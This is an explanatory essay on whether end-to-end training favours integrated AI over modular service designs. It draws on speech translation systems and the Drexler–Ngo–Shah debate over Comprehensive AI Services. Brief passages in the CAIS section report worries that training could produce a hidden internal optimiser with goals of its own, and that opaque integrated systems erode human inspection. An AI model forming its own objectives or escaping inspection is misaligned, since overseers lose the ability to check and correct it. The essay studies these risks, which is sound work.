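# Does the success of end-to-end learning favour integrated AI over modular designs?

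## What end-to-end, modular and integrated mean

In end-to-end learning, one training process adjusts all the learned parts of an artificial intelligence (AI) system together, from the raw input to the final output. The older approach splits a job into pieces, builds a component for each and connects the components. Engineers use both, often inside the same product. The choice also affects what very capable AI will look like. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI would consist of many bounded systems working together. The AI researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah replied that systems trained as a whole tend to beat systems assembled from designed parts, and that this would probably hold for general intelligence too.

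In this dispute, people use "modular" for at least two different properties, and they often treat "end-to-end" and "integrated" as synonyms, although they mean different things. Speech translation software shows the differences well, because engineers have built both modular and end-to-end versions of it.

### A translator in three parts

Suppose someone speaks a sentence in Spanish and a listener wants to hear it in English. For a long time, systems that did this usually had three components, which *Introducing Translatotron* (Jia and Weiss, 2019) describes: a recogniser that transcribes the speech as text, a translator that turns the Spanish text into English text, and a synthetic voice that reads the English aloud. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Many commercial products used it, including Google Translate.

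Each component is a module, meaning a part that does an identifiable job and exchanges limited information with the other parts. People chose the three jobs, so these are designed modules. People also train them separately. The recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, the translator from pairs of texts in two languages, and the voice from text paired with recorded speech. Each has its own measure of error, and none of these measures the quality of the final spoken English. According to *SpeechT* (2025), this arrangement lets engineers optimise each component individually and easily swap in a translator that specialises in legal or medical language.

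An interface is the channel through which modules pass information. In the cascade, the interface is text, which leaves out some of what speech conveys. Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, give the example of the English sentence "this is my niece, Lucy". Depending on the speaker's intonation, Lucy is either the niece or the person being addressed, and the two meanings require quite different Japanese sentences. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a translation module that receives only the transcript lacks the information to choose between them.

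Sperber and Paulik also put the point in terms of probability. Write X for the sound, S for a transcript and T for a translation. An ideal system would choose the T with the highest P(T | X), the probability of the translation given the sound. That probability equals a sum over every possible transcript S of

P(T | S, X) × P(S | X),

or how likely the translation is given both the transcript and the sound, times how likely the transcript is given the sound. A cascade computes something cheaper. It replaces P(T | S, X) with P(T | S), which discards the sound as soon as a transcript exists, and this is where Lucy's intonation disappears. It then replaces the sum over all transcripts with the single best one, so that when the recogniser gets a word wrong the translator works from the wrong word. There is a more mundane problem as well: recognisers often produce unpunctuated transcripts of casual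 speech, while translators have typically learned from written prose.

### The same job, trained end to end

A single neural network could replace the three components. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) defines end-to-end learning as applying gradient-based learning to a system as a whole.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are random at the start of training. Engineers feed in a recording of a Spanish sentence as a list of numbers. The first layer combines those numbers according to its weights and passes the results to the next layer, and so on, until the last layer produces numbers that encode English speech. A formula called the loss calculates a single number for how far this output is from a correct English version. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from that number to calculate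 how the loss would change if each weight, from the first layer to the last, changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with other recordings.

A small example shows how the backward pass works. Suppose three parts in sequence each multiply their input by one weight, and the weights are 2, 3 and 0.5, so an input of 1 gives an output of 3. The right answer is 4, and the loss is the square of the gap, which is 1. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss is −3 for the first weight, −2 for the second and −12 for the third. Moving each weight against its slope, by a hundredth of the slope's size, changes the weights to 2.03, 3.02 and 0.62. The output rises to about 3.80 and the loss falls to about 0.04. The slope for the first weight is −2 × 3 × 0.5, where −2 comes from the error in the output and 3 and 0.5 are the weights of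 the later parts. The correction to the first part therefore depends on what the later parts do with its output. In a speech translator trained this way, the layers nearest the microphone are adjusted to improve the final English, whether or not that would make for a better transcript.

This only works if a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. When a recogniser outputs text, a small change to its weights usually leaves the chosen word the same and occasionally switches it to a different one, so there is no useful slope to pass back. Sperber and Paulik note that using a transcript as the interface prevents end-to-end training by backpropagation, at least without workarounds. Designers who want joint training can instead pass along hidden representations, which are lists of numbers taken from inside the recogniser. These can carry tone of voice or uncertainty between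 two words, but a person can't simply read them like a transcript.

Google's first direct speech-to-speech model, Translatotron, appeared in 2019, and Jia and Weiss reported that its translations were still worse than those of a conventional cascade. Misiunas and Ablavatski (2025), in *Real-time speech-to-speech translation*, describe a newer model now used in Google's video calls. One part of the network summarises the preceding ten seconds of sound. Another predicts the translated speech as a stream of tokens, small coded units of audio, and training applies a loss to every token. The standard delay is two seconds, compared with four or five for earlier cascades. The translation company DeepL (2026) launched a voice model, Aure v2, in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepL Unveils Aure v2, Its Fastest Voice AI Translator Yet*, reports that it also combines the three steps in a single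 model.

In practice, systems called end-to-end are seldom entirely so. Translatotron relied on a separately trained component to turn its output into sound waves. The model that Misiunas and Ablavatski describe learned from examples made partly by a cascade, in which a recogniser transcribed the source audio, a machine translator translated the transcripts, and a synthetic voice spoke the translations. Google's Pixel 10 phones run the new model and also keep a cascade to cover more languages. Sperber and Paulik regard the cascade and the direct model as two extremes with many designs in between, which seems right.

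### Two questions inside the word "modular"

Someone who calls a system modular may mean that engineers trained its parts separately. The same person may instead mean that the parts have distinct jobs which people specified in advance. In the cascade both are true, and it is easy to assume that they always go together. They can vary independently:

| | People specified the jobs | Training produced the jobs |
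|---|---|---|
| **Parts trained separately** | The three-part speech cascade | Early deep networks, trained one layer at a time |
| **Parts trained jointly** | A recogniser and a translator, joined and trained as one | A mixture of experts, whose sub-networks specialise during training |

Bahar, Bieschke and colleagues built the joined recogniser and translator in *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation* (2020). They kept the two familiar components but trained all their weights together. On four tasks, the system outperformed ordinary cascades by up to 1.8% in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human reference translations. It also outperformed direct models, which aren't divided into a recogniser and a translator. Joint training can therefore improve results even when people keep the division of labour, so evidence for joint training is not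 necessarily evidence against designed modules.

Google's second Translatotron belongs in the same cell of the table. According to Google Research's *High-Quality, Robust and Responsible Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation*, it has four major components: an encoder for the incoming speech, a decoder that produces the phonemes (the basic sounds) of the target language, a synthesizer, and an attention module that connects them. Jia, Ramanovich and colleagues (2022) state in *Translatotron 2* that the whole system can still learn end to end. A caution from Glasmachers applies to all such designs. The wiring of a network suggests a role for each part, such as "recogniser", but joint training does not make the part keep to that role, and it is hard to check afterwards whether it did.

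A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each input through only a few of them. Training usually adjusts this routing along with the rest of the network. Drexler cites a Google translation system of this kind with 137 billion adjustable parameters, in which different experts came to specialise according to syntax and meaning. Such experts are learned modules, because their roles emerged without anyone specifying them.

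The remaining cell is mostly of historical interest. Glasmachers recalls that the rise of deep learning began with networks trained layer by layer. Each layer learned from a substitute objective independent of the network's final task, such as reconstructing the layer's own input. During that stage, the layer received no error signal from the final output, and researchers didn't specify which features it should pick out. Glasmachers calls this the exact opposite of end-to-end learning, and most researchers now consider it obsolete.

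A system is integrated if its parts share information so freely that their jobs cannot easily be separated. Neither axis of the table covers this property. It describes the finished system, whereas "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained. End-to-end training may produce an integrated system or, as seems to happen in mixtures of experts, one with fairly distinct learned modules. Which it produces in a given network is an empirical question.

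### Comprehensive AI Services and the dispute of January 2019

In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a service is an AI system that performs a bounded task with bounded resources. His example is translating written language. The task ends when the text is translated, even if doing it superbly takes deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. The collection of services can be generally intelligent even if no single service is, because the services include developing new ones for tasks that the existing ones don't cover. Drexler contrasted this with the more familiar picture of advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals.

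CAIS allows end-to-end training. A speech translator trained as one network would still be a service, because its job, inputs and outputs would be known even though its internals were opaque. CAIS does require that people can specify the jobs of services and the interfaces between them without losing too much performance.

Ngo posted *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* on 12 January 2019, and Shah published a summary of Drexler's report the same month, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Ngo had written his comments before reading Shah's summary, so neither was following the other. Both largely accepted Drexler's forecast that capable services would arrive before any single general system, but they disputed what would happen afterwards. Shah, generalising from the record of deep learning, expected a single system to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once anyone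 could build one. Ngo did not object to an AI made of learned modules, and doubted only that modules and interfaces designed by humans could compete with them. He also pointed to human beings, the only known example of general intelligence, as a reason to expect something agent-like.

These claims concern performance, and whether integrated systems would also be more dangerous is a separate question. In the discussion beneath the summary, Shah asked whether future systems will be transparent and modular or opaque and well integrated, and whether, if they are opaque and integrated, they will pursue long-term goals in the way that worries safety researchers. Shah and Drexler disagreed about the structure of future systems, but Shah was much less sure that they disagreed about the goals. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that even an integrated system would stay specialised for its bounded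 task and would not search broadly for long-term plans, but still worried that training might produce, somewhere inside a network, a process that optimises for an objective of its own.

Speech translation shows how different the two claims can be. The move to a single network roughly halved the delay, but no one thinks it gave the software goals of its own. It did make one kind of check harder. A cascade produces a transcript that an application can show to the user, and as Sperber and Paulik point out, a direct model does not easily offer this. The model that Misiunas and Ablavatski describe does produce text alongside its audio, partly so that engineers can score it. A design made of services does not guarantee safety either. Drexler himself warned that services could empower bad actors, or help someone build the kind of agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary.

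Ngo expected unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services, but judged the services significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. If both views are right, competition pushes developers towards the riskier design, and Ngo did not think the world should count on global coordination to stop them.

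## The case that integrated systems will win

Ngo and Shah both expected integrated systems to perform better in the end, but for different reasons. Shah relied mainly on the history of machine learning. Ngo drew on that history, and also on the nature of complex tasks and the human mind.

### The record of built-in knowledge

The computer scientist Rich Sutton put the historical argument in its most general form in *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay about AI research as a whole that he posted in March 2019, two months after the exchange about CAIS. He argued that general methods that can use more computation have ended up far more effective than methods that depend on human knowledge of a particular problem.

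Sutton describes the same sequence in field after field. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps in the short term. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. Then someone succeeds with an opposing approach, based on search or learning, that keeps improving as computation gets cheaper. Sutton attributes this pattern to the length of research projects. Within one project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so using their own knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

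In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. In speech recognition, a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, a research agency of the US military, set statistical methods against programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. The statistical methods won, and were later replaced by deep learning, which relies even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern networks have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small set of weights across the whole image.

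A designed module contains human knowledge, because someone has decided that its job is worth separating from the rest and that the interface can carry everything the next module needs. If Sutton is right about human knowledge in general, such decisions should help a system early on and limit it later, but this extends his essay's argument. The 1997 chess program used little learning, so its victory is not evidence for end-to-end training. Sutton objects to building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, but does not discuss whether a system should have parts. A highly modular system could satisfy him, as long as search or learning had found the modules.

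### Shah's claim and its conditions

Shah applied the historical argument directly to CAIS. Shah claimed that, given enough compute, data and model size, an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent, modular collection of services on any particular task. The claim covers only task performance, so a collection of services could still be cheaper to build, or easier to inspect and repair.

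Shah gave four reasons in support. The first was that moving from modular designs to end-to-end deep learning had brought large gains in vision, language processing and robotics. This is the strongest of the four because it is the only one that compares AI systems with each other, though the claim needs checking field by field.

The other three come from human thought. Academics who work in two disciplines can sometimes carry an idea from one to the other and contribute something that more experienced specialists could not. If problem-solving methods transfer in such unobvious ways, a system that keeps the disciplines apart will miss some of them. Drexler, by contrast, expects useful direct links between distant skills to be sparse. The example is suggestive but selected, since few people hear about the borrowed ideas that led nowhere. Shah also pointed to psychology, where explicit theories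 of human behaviour remain much worse than ordinary people's implicit understanding of each other, despite a huge amount of research.

The last consideration answers the objection that people tackle large tasks in a very structured way, with plans, departments and divisions of labour, which looks like evidence for services. Shah hypothesised that people do this because their brains are small and their experience is limited, so they can't get the benefits of a less structured approach. That may be true, but Shah did not test it.

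About two years later, Shah restated the claim in terms of a threshold. In Shah's view, every task has a level of resources (compute, data and model size combined) at which an end-to-end system overtakes a structured one, and this level is higher for harder tasks. Below it, the structured system usually does better.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this prediction. Suppose that R is 100 today and grows tenfold every two years, and that three tasks have thresholds of 10, 500 and 50,000. End-to-end systems already lead on the easiest task. They take the lead on the middle one within two years, when R reaches 1,000, and on the hardest within six, when R reaches 100,000. By then people will have started using structured systems for something harder still, with a threshold of perhaps 5 million, and end-to-end systems will need another four years to catch up. At every date, then, structured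 systems handle the most complex work that anyone can automate while end-to-end systems take over older work. Shah expected this pattern to hold until AI reached slightly beyond human level, and made no prediction after that.

Ngo suggested a reason why services would come first. Deep learning might keep succeeding wherever training data is plentiful, without learning to reason in general ways. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

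The threshold makes the claim hard to refute. If a team of services beats a single model today, Shah can reply that R has not yet reached R\*(t) for that task. One comparison at one level of resources is therefore weak evidence. Better evidence would come from giving both kinds of system more compute and data and measuring how the gap changes. If the services' lead holds or grows over a large range, that would count against the claim.

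Shah also conceded that structured systems generalise better to conditions unlike those of their training, which makes them more robust, more flexible and better at transferring skills. The later restatement therefore limits the end-to-end advantage to the training distribution, meaning cases like those the system saw in training. Such cases may make up nearly all of a translator's work, but they make up much less of the work of a system meant to handle whatever comes up.

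Integrated systems could displace separate services without anyone building a single giant system from scratch. One reader of Shah's summary imagined a language model that serves several text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation program, each of which sends back its errors to improve the shared model. Shah broadly agreed that such designs are possible, but expected the shared representation to become harder for people to interpret as the services adapted to one another. On this view, engineers could integrate services one improvement at a time and lose the transparency that made CAIS attractive without deciding to give it up.

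### Tasks that do not divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo argued that many complex tasks have no good dividing lines, and used writing the comments as an example. Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed often during the writing. Ngo could not see how separate services would share the work of understanding a high-level idea, or how a service that understood it would interact with one that wrote essays.

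Designers could assign the understanding to one service and the prose to another. The first would then have to send the second something, perhaps a summary, which would leave things out. If drafting a sentence exposed a misunderstanding, the summary would have to change, so information would need to flow in both directions throughout. The services could exchange hidden representations instead of text, but then people could no longer easily read the messages.

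Ngo objected to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate, not to modular artificial general intelligence (AGI) as such. Ngo thought people are not smart enough to know which cognitive structures or representations work best, so a design that depends on that knowledge will lose to one that learns the answer. CAIS does depend on it. If a service could be anything that performs useful computation, each lobe of the human brain would count as one, and calling the lobes services would not make the brain any safer.

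Ngo thought the same objection probably applied, though less strongly, to iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training AI by breaking hard questions into easier ones. The proposal allows questions to be divided through several layers in ways no person can follow, as long as people can do the final pieces.

In February 2025, OpenAI released software for a task much like Ngo's. Deep Research searches the web for five to thirty minutes and writes a report with citations. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained its design that month in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. At an earlier startup, Tobin had built agents in the more usual way, as a graph of operations in which people fix the sequence of steps and language models make decisions at certain points. Prototypes were quick to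 build but soon failed in real use, because the designers could not anticipate every situation and the models had learned tasks that only resembled the decisions they now had to make. For Deep Research, OpenAI instead trained one model on whole browsing tasks, so that it could change its strategy based on what it found.

One of Tobin's two complaints was that the models in a graph had not been trained for what they had to do. Engineers could fix this by training the models on the final outcome, while keeping the designed division of labour. That would not fix his other complaint, that designers fail to foresee some situations, which is the one that supports Ngo's argument. Fulford thought that a graph still makes sense for a predictable workflow, and Tobin preferred to put firm rules, such as keeping a model away from a certain database, in human-written code. Fulford also credited much of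 the product's analytical ability to the underlying model, o3, so end-to-end training on browsing explains only part of its success. Both speakers had a product to promote, and experience with different systems at different companies is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, went further in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview from June 2025. Engineers had built elaborate programs that called a language model many times to imitate careful reasoning. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, made such programs unnecessary and in many ways harmful. Brown expected something similar to happen to the scaffolding that engineers were building around reasoning models, and to routers, which choose the model that handles each request. Brown still thought these things worth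 building if they improved a product now, but advised against spending six months on one. Brown also works on large groups of AI agents that cooperate and compete, and so is not predicting an end to the division of labour. Like Ngo's argument, the prediction is about structure that people design by hand.

### Shared faculties and the size of a service

Ngo saw another advantage that a unified system would have even if designers found good ways to divide tasks. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of the things they do. A legal service and a medical service would both need to understand language and predict how people will react, and building those abilities once is probably cheaper than building them twice. A system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would also remove the need to train a new service for each one.

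Ngo later illustrated this with the job of a chief executive. There are few chief executives to learn from, and no one can realistically simulate everything that affects a company's strategy, so a service trained specifically for the job would be short of data. Ngo expected an AI to learn general skills on other tasks, where data is plentiful, and apply them to the executive's job. The language model GPT-2 had given an early hint that this could work. It learned to predict the next word in a text, and achieved state-of-the-art results on other language tasks without specific training for them.

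Ngo expected the unified system to be better at unfamiliar tasks, which is in tension with Shah's concession that structured systems generalise better to unfamiliar conditions. Both could be right if learning a new task from broad experience is a different ability from coping with odd cases of a familiar one, but neither worked this out. Services can also share components, as Drexler replied, so the saving favours a single system only if sharing through an interface loses something important.

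Ngo summed up the objections to CAIS as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make individually safe and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. To perform a new task with many weak services, the orchestrator (the program or model that divides the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results) would need a broad understanding of the world. It might also have to plan and monitor work over long periods, and Ngo doubted that training could keep it as bounded as the services it directs. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the orchestrator from bounded services too, which would again raise the question of whether a system divided in that way can compete.

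The dilemma holds only if no intermediate size of service is both safe enough and useful enough. Ngo gave reasons to worry about each extreme but did not rule out such a size. The economist Robin Hanson also framed the disagreement around the size of services in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). In his reading, Drexler's critics accept that people can see and control interfaces more easily than the insides of services, but suspect that efficiency will create large "lumps", services so broad that splitting them would be very wasteful. Hanson compared this with a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Firms tend to make things themselves when the work needs close coordination with their central decisions, or when they would struggle to write a useful contract with an outsider. Ngo's example of essay-writing looks like work of that sort. Where neither reason applies, Hanson noted,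 smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

### The human precedent

Ngo used humans as a starting point for predicting what AGI will be like. Humans are agent-like and pursue open-ended goals. Evolution produced them through semi-random search with a great deal of computation, and if AI progress comes largely from a similar process, it may well have a similar result. Humans also learned, both as a species and as individuals, by interacting with the world in a fairly unconstrained way. Ngo wrote that many researchers expected to reach superhuman AGI by similar means, training agents in simulated worlds. People might use such agents as services, but the agents would not have the limits that CAIS assumes.

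Ngo called this a basic prior, an initial expectation that other evidence can revise, and a single example can't support much more than that. The example also supports a conclusion about agents more directly than one about integration. A mind could pursue open-ended goals and still consist of distinct parts, and the remark about the lobes of the brain suggests that Ngo saw no conflict between the two. How far the human mind is integrated, and whether the pressures that shaped it also act on engineers, are questions for biology.

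Ngo also argued that researchers may prefer to build a single goal-directed agent, even if another route to AGI is equally good, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals.

### The argument as eight premises

Together, these considerations support the forecast that services will arrive first and later be replaced by systems that learn their internal organisation through training. The forecast depends on the following premises.

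1. On many tasks where engineers have tried both, systems trained end to end have overtaken systems assembled from designed modules. (Empirical: a claim about the past.)
2. The reason is that training finds better jobs, interfaces and representations than people can specify, and this holds for tasks in general. (Empirical: an explanation of the record.)
3. For each task there is a level of compute, data and model size beyond which the end-to-end system performs better, and developers will reach it for most tasks that matter. (Empirical: partly a forecast.)
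4. Many valuable tasks do not split into subtasks that need to exchange only a little information. (Empirical: a claim about tasks.)
5. Different tasks draw so heavily on the same faculties that one system with those faculties is more efficient than many services. (Empirical: a claim about tasks and costs.)
6. A search process produced the human mind as an integrated, agent-like whole, so a similar process should produce similar AI. (The first half is empirical. The second is an inference by analogy.)
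7. End-to-end training tends to produce systems whose parts cannot easily be separated. (Empirical: a claim about trained networks.)
8. Developers will adopt the design that performs better, even if it is harder to inspect. (Empirical: a forecast about people and firms.)

The record in premise 1 is mostly of single tasks such as recognising speech. Even if it is as strong as Shah believed, it shows at most that each service should be one network trained as a whole, which CAIS allows. In a related reply, Drexler said that a broad set of tasks has no single goal to train towards. The step from many well-trained services to one general system depends on the shared faculties of premise 5 or the human analogy of premise 6. Shah's original summary predicted that a single agent would outperform the services at most tasks, but the more careful version is about one task at a time.

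Ngo's and Shah's arguments also rest on different assumptions about trained networks. Shah's prediction of opaque, well-integrated systems depends on premise 7. Ngo's argument would still hold if training produced tidy modules, as long as people could not have specified them in advance. But it would be much weaker if people could understand those modules after training and rebuild the system around them.

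Hanson thought that the critics were reading too much into a recent trend. Machine-learning systems have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but even the best of them had a lot of structure in 2019, and he expected systems of much larger scope to need a lot more. Particular kinds of systems have become more or less integrated many times, and those changes have not been much evidence of an overall direction. He also recalled that people have often overestimated how easy it is to build huge firms or large unstructured software. These points mainly challenge premises 2 and 3, which take a pattern from tasks that engineers have already automated and extend it to harder ones. They do not dispute the record on the tasks already automated.

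Premise 8 gets less attention than the others, though Shah's concession is relevant to it. A hospital might accept slightly worse results on ordinary cases for a system that handles unusual ones better. If many buyers make that choice, services could stay in use long after end-to-end systems outperform them on the usual tests.

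## The case for composing services

Drexler called end-to-end learning's advances in games, locomotion and neural network design startling. He expected developers to keep using it to build very good individual services, but he thought broad ability would come from combining those services.

### Many tasks, many measures of success

End-to-end training needs a known input, a known output and a way to score the result. For a speech translator, these are easy to name. Drexler asked what they would be for a system that must hold conversations, guide vehicles, carry out AI research and do much else. Developers can score a driving system, which turns camera images into wheel and pedal movements, on safe trips, but they need a different score for a conversational system, which turns words into words. A general system would need a great many such combinations of input, output and score, and Drexler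 did not see how one training process could serve them all well.

He suggested to Shah that people overlook this because they generalise from narrow systems, whose parts form a chain. In the speech cascade, for example, every part contributes to one output, so the error in that output can guide changes to all of them. Drexler expected broadly capable systems to look more like networks that are wider than they are deep. In such a network, a mistranslated sentence provides little guidance for correcting the part that steers a car.

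Developers could add up the errors from different tasks and train on the total, but the total depends on the scale they use for each task. Suppose driving and conversation share a weight, and raising it would improve driving but worsen conversation, with a slope of −3 for the driving loss and 2 for the conversation loss. The total slope is −1, so training raises the weight. If they scored conversation on a scale ten times as large, its slope would be 20 and the total 17, so training would lower the weight. Drexler described a real case. When the AI company DeepMind trained agents to play several Atari video games, the scores of different games were not comparable, and researchers had to keep adjusting them to get a useful learning signal. Such adjustments can work, so the difficulty is practical and may shrink as methods improve.

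Drexler gave witty conversation and skilful driving as an example of two services that a general system might offer. He found it implausible that the best way to develop both was to train a single system by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to rewards for its results. He preferred a set of distinct resources: knowledge of how vehicles move, interpretation of the scene, predictions of what people on the road will do and, linked to these, resources for talking with passengers about travel or philosophy. He based this judgement about efficiency mainly on the fact that researchers still struggled to transfer skills even between similar games. Later driving systems have made it possible to check that judgement.

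Drexler also thought that components would cope better with unusual situations if they learned their job in depth, outside any one application. Children often chase balls in playgrounds but seldom into the road, so a system that learns only from driving may never form a good model of this behaviour. A component that had learned about human behaviour in many settings could help the driving system predict it. Similarly, a system for theoretical physics might be poor at discovering the mathematics it needs, and would do better to use a system that specialises in mathematics. Drexler regarded this reuse as a powerful form of transfer learning, in which what a system learns from one task helps with another.

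The playground example shows that a driving system needs experience from beyond the road, but not that this experience has to sit in a separate component. A single network could be trained on video of both roads and playgrounds, including children chasing balls. Drexler was comparing his components with systems that learn within one task. Ngo considered a similar shortage of data about chief executives and drew the opposite conclusion, favouring a single system with general skills.

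### Integration inside and outside the box

Drexler argued that a collection of services can be as integrated and flexible as a single general agent. Many people expect the agent to have an advantage, but he considered this an illusion that comes from describing the agent without its mechanism. An agent that can plan a chemical synthesis and a budget needs both abilities and some means of using them together, and calling it an agent does not explain what that means is. A collection of services needs the same things, and in Drexler's model coordination is itself a service, which can present all the others to a user through one seamless interface. He therefore treated the "comprehensive" in CAIS as equivalent to the "general" in AGI. On his account, anyone who claims that an AGI agent could provide services beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, perhaps as infeasible.

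Defining the services as comprehensive doesn't settle how well they would perform or what they would cost, which is what Ngo and Shah were arguing about. Also, if training integrates two abilities inside a network, developers can use the result without understanding how it works, as they already do with translation.

Drexler thought that structured systems look more burdensome than they are when people start by imagining a unitary system and then ask how to divide it. Ngo does this in the essay-writing example, starting with a task that one mind performs and looking for ways to divide it. Developers in 2019 mostly started from the parts. To make a self-driving car that talks, they would combine components for vision, planning, speech recognition and the interpretation of meaning, without ever having a general system to divide. This is a fair description of engineering at the time, but it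 supports Drexler's forecast only if developers keep working this way.

Drexler told Shah that any mechanism that integrates abilities inside an opaque agent should work equally well between services. Services could send each other vectors (lists of numbers) instead of text, and developers could jointly tune services that often work together. The combined recogniser and translator that Bahar and colleagues built suggests that this can work. Shah's worry about lost transparency applies here too, because closer integration makes it harder to tell what information a given service lacks.

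Drexler expected services to need direct connections only rarely. He predicted few useful links between fields such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek, particle physics, image interpretation, algorithm design and traffic planning. The number of possible links grows quickly with the number of services, from 21 for seven services to 499,500 for 1,000. If each of the 1,000 needed to work closely with only ten others, developers would have to build 5,000 links, about 1% of the possible total. If most pairs could benefit from a link, a design with separate services would either miss many of those benefits or need so many links that the services would be hard to keep separate.

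Drexler held that the sparseness lies in the tasks themselves. Shah thought it came from the limits of human minds, but did not know how to argue for that. Drexler's main evidence is companies. A chemical manufacturer employs people in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, who can learn their jobs in parallel because each body of knowledge depends little on the others. Their managers need only a limited part of what each one knows. Drexler argued that merging this daily work would bring little benefit even without human limits on communication. But everyone in the company has those limits, so the example is consistent with both explanations.

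The mixture-of-experts translation system is better evidence, because the sub-networks, or experts, that specialised in it were not human. But its designers required some division of labour by using only a few experts for each input, so training determined only what the experts specialised in. The experts are also learned modules, so Ngo could accept the finding without accepting services that people define.

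A reader of the exchange proposed a more direct test, which is to train two networks on unrelated tasks, such as playing a Mario game and translating Greek, connect their internal layers and see how large the connection weights become in training. Weights near zero would favour Drexler's view. A stricter version would also compare each network's performance with and without the connections, since large weights don't necessarily improve performance.

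### Matching tasks to services

A collection of services needs a way to find the right one for each request. Drexler pictured a space in which every task has a position and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor, and broader services cover larger regions.

He also suggested that developers might build such a space by training networks to represent both tasks and services as vectors, called embeddings, so that each task lands near the services that perform it well. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the total by the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a result near 0 usually means that the task and service are unrelated.

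As an invented example, take a space with only three dimensions, for language, vision and medicine. A request for a written report on a chest X-ray has the vector (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3. Three services are available, each with a vector of length 5:

| Service | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of medical scans | (0, 3, 4) | 14/15, or about 0.93 |
| Captioner of photographs | (3, 4, 0) | 11/15, or about 0.73 |
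| Translator of medical records | (4, 0, 3) | 10/15, or about 0.67 |

The system would choose the service that reads scans. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions, and training determines what they represent. Speed is not a serious obstacle. Drexler cited an algorithm that could find 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba was using it to recommend products. He also noted that neural networks use similar operations internally, for example when a mixture of experts chooses which sub-networks to activate. The same kind of mechanism could therefore connect abilities both within a network and between separate services.

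Some requests will fall outside what existing services can do. Drexler's system would pass these to slower services that develop new ones, perhaps by training a known type of network on new data. AI research systems would support these development services, and could look for new architectures and training methods. The first user would have to wait for the new service to be developed, which would also take extra computation, but later users could use it immediately.

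The search can match a stated task to a service, but it does not show how to divide a task that needs several services. The best match in the table scores zero for language, so it could interpret the X-ray but not write the report. An orchestrator would have to identify both jobs in the request and arrange for the services to share what they need. That seems manageable for X-rays. Dividing the work is the hard part for Ngo's essay, because the ideas and the prose change together, and finding nearby services in a vector space does not show where to divide it.

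### What Drexler conceded after language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. In July 2023, Drexler compared the report, section by section, with what had happened since. He conceded most on the argument that a single general agent hides complexity without reducing it. He wrote that large language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut this argument by suggesting how one system can contain broad abilities. He had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, and now a single general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He also allowed that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had reduced their value.

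Language models also weaken Drexler's argument about the many measures of success, more than he acknowledged. A model like GPT-2 learns from one score, its success at predicting the next word. People write about law, chemistry and driving, and they publish translations and computer code, so that score rewards some knowledge of all of them. It is still only a substitute for the results users want, because a good prediction of what a doctor might write is not always good medical advice. Developers usually train a model further before offering it for such work. Still, they had found one training process that gave a system a useful start on a very wide range of tasks, and in 2019 Drexler had doubted that this idea even made sense.

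Drexler maintained that practical applications remain specialised. Developers adapt a general model to a task through further training on selected data, reinforcement learning or written instructions, which makes it cheaper to run and more reliable. They also connect it to other models and tools. Drexler expected the best general-purpose language systems to use several models, even for work that consists mostly of language. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones.

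An adapted language model fits Drexler's definition of a service if its task and resources are bounded. But in his 2019 report, developers reach broad ability by composing narrower parts, whereas by 2023 they often started with a broad model and made narrower services from it. The later approach is close to what Ngo expected from shared faculties.

Earlier in 2023, Drexler had proposed the open agency model, a design that suits such models. It applies to large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug. Several AI models propose plans, and others criticise and compare them to help people choose. Separate agents then carry out the chosen steps within set budgets and schedules, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Booking a trip can work the same way on a small scale, with one system suggesting itineraries, another advising on the choice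 and a third making the reservations.

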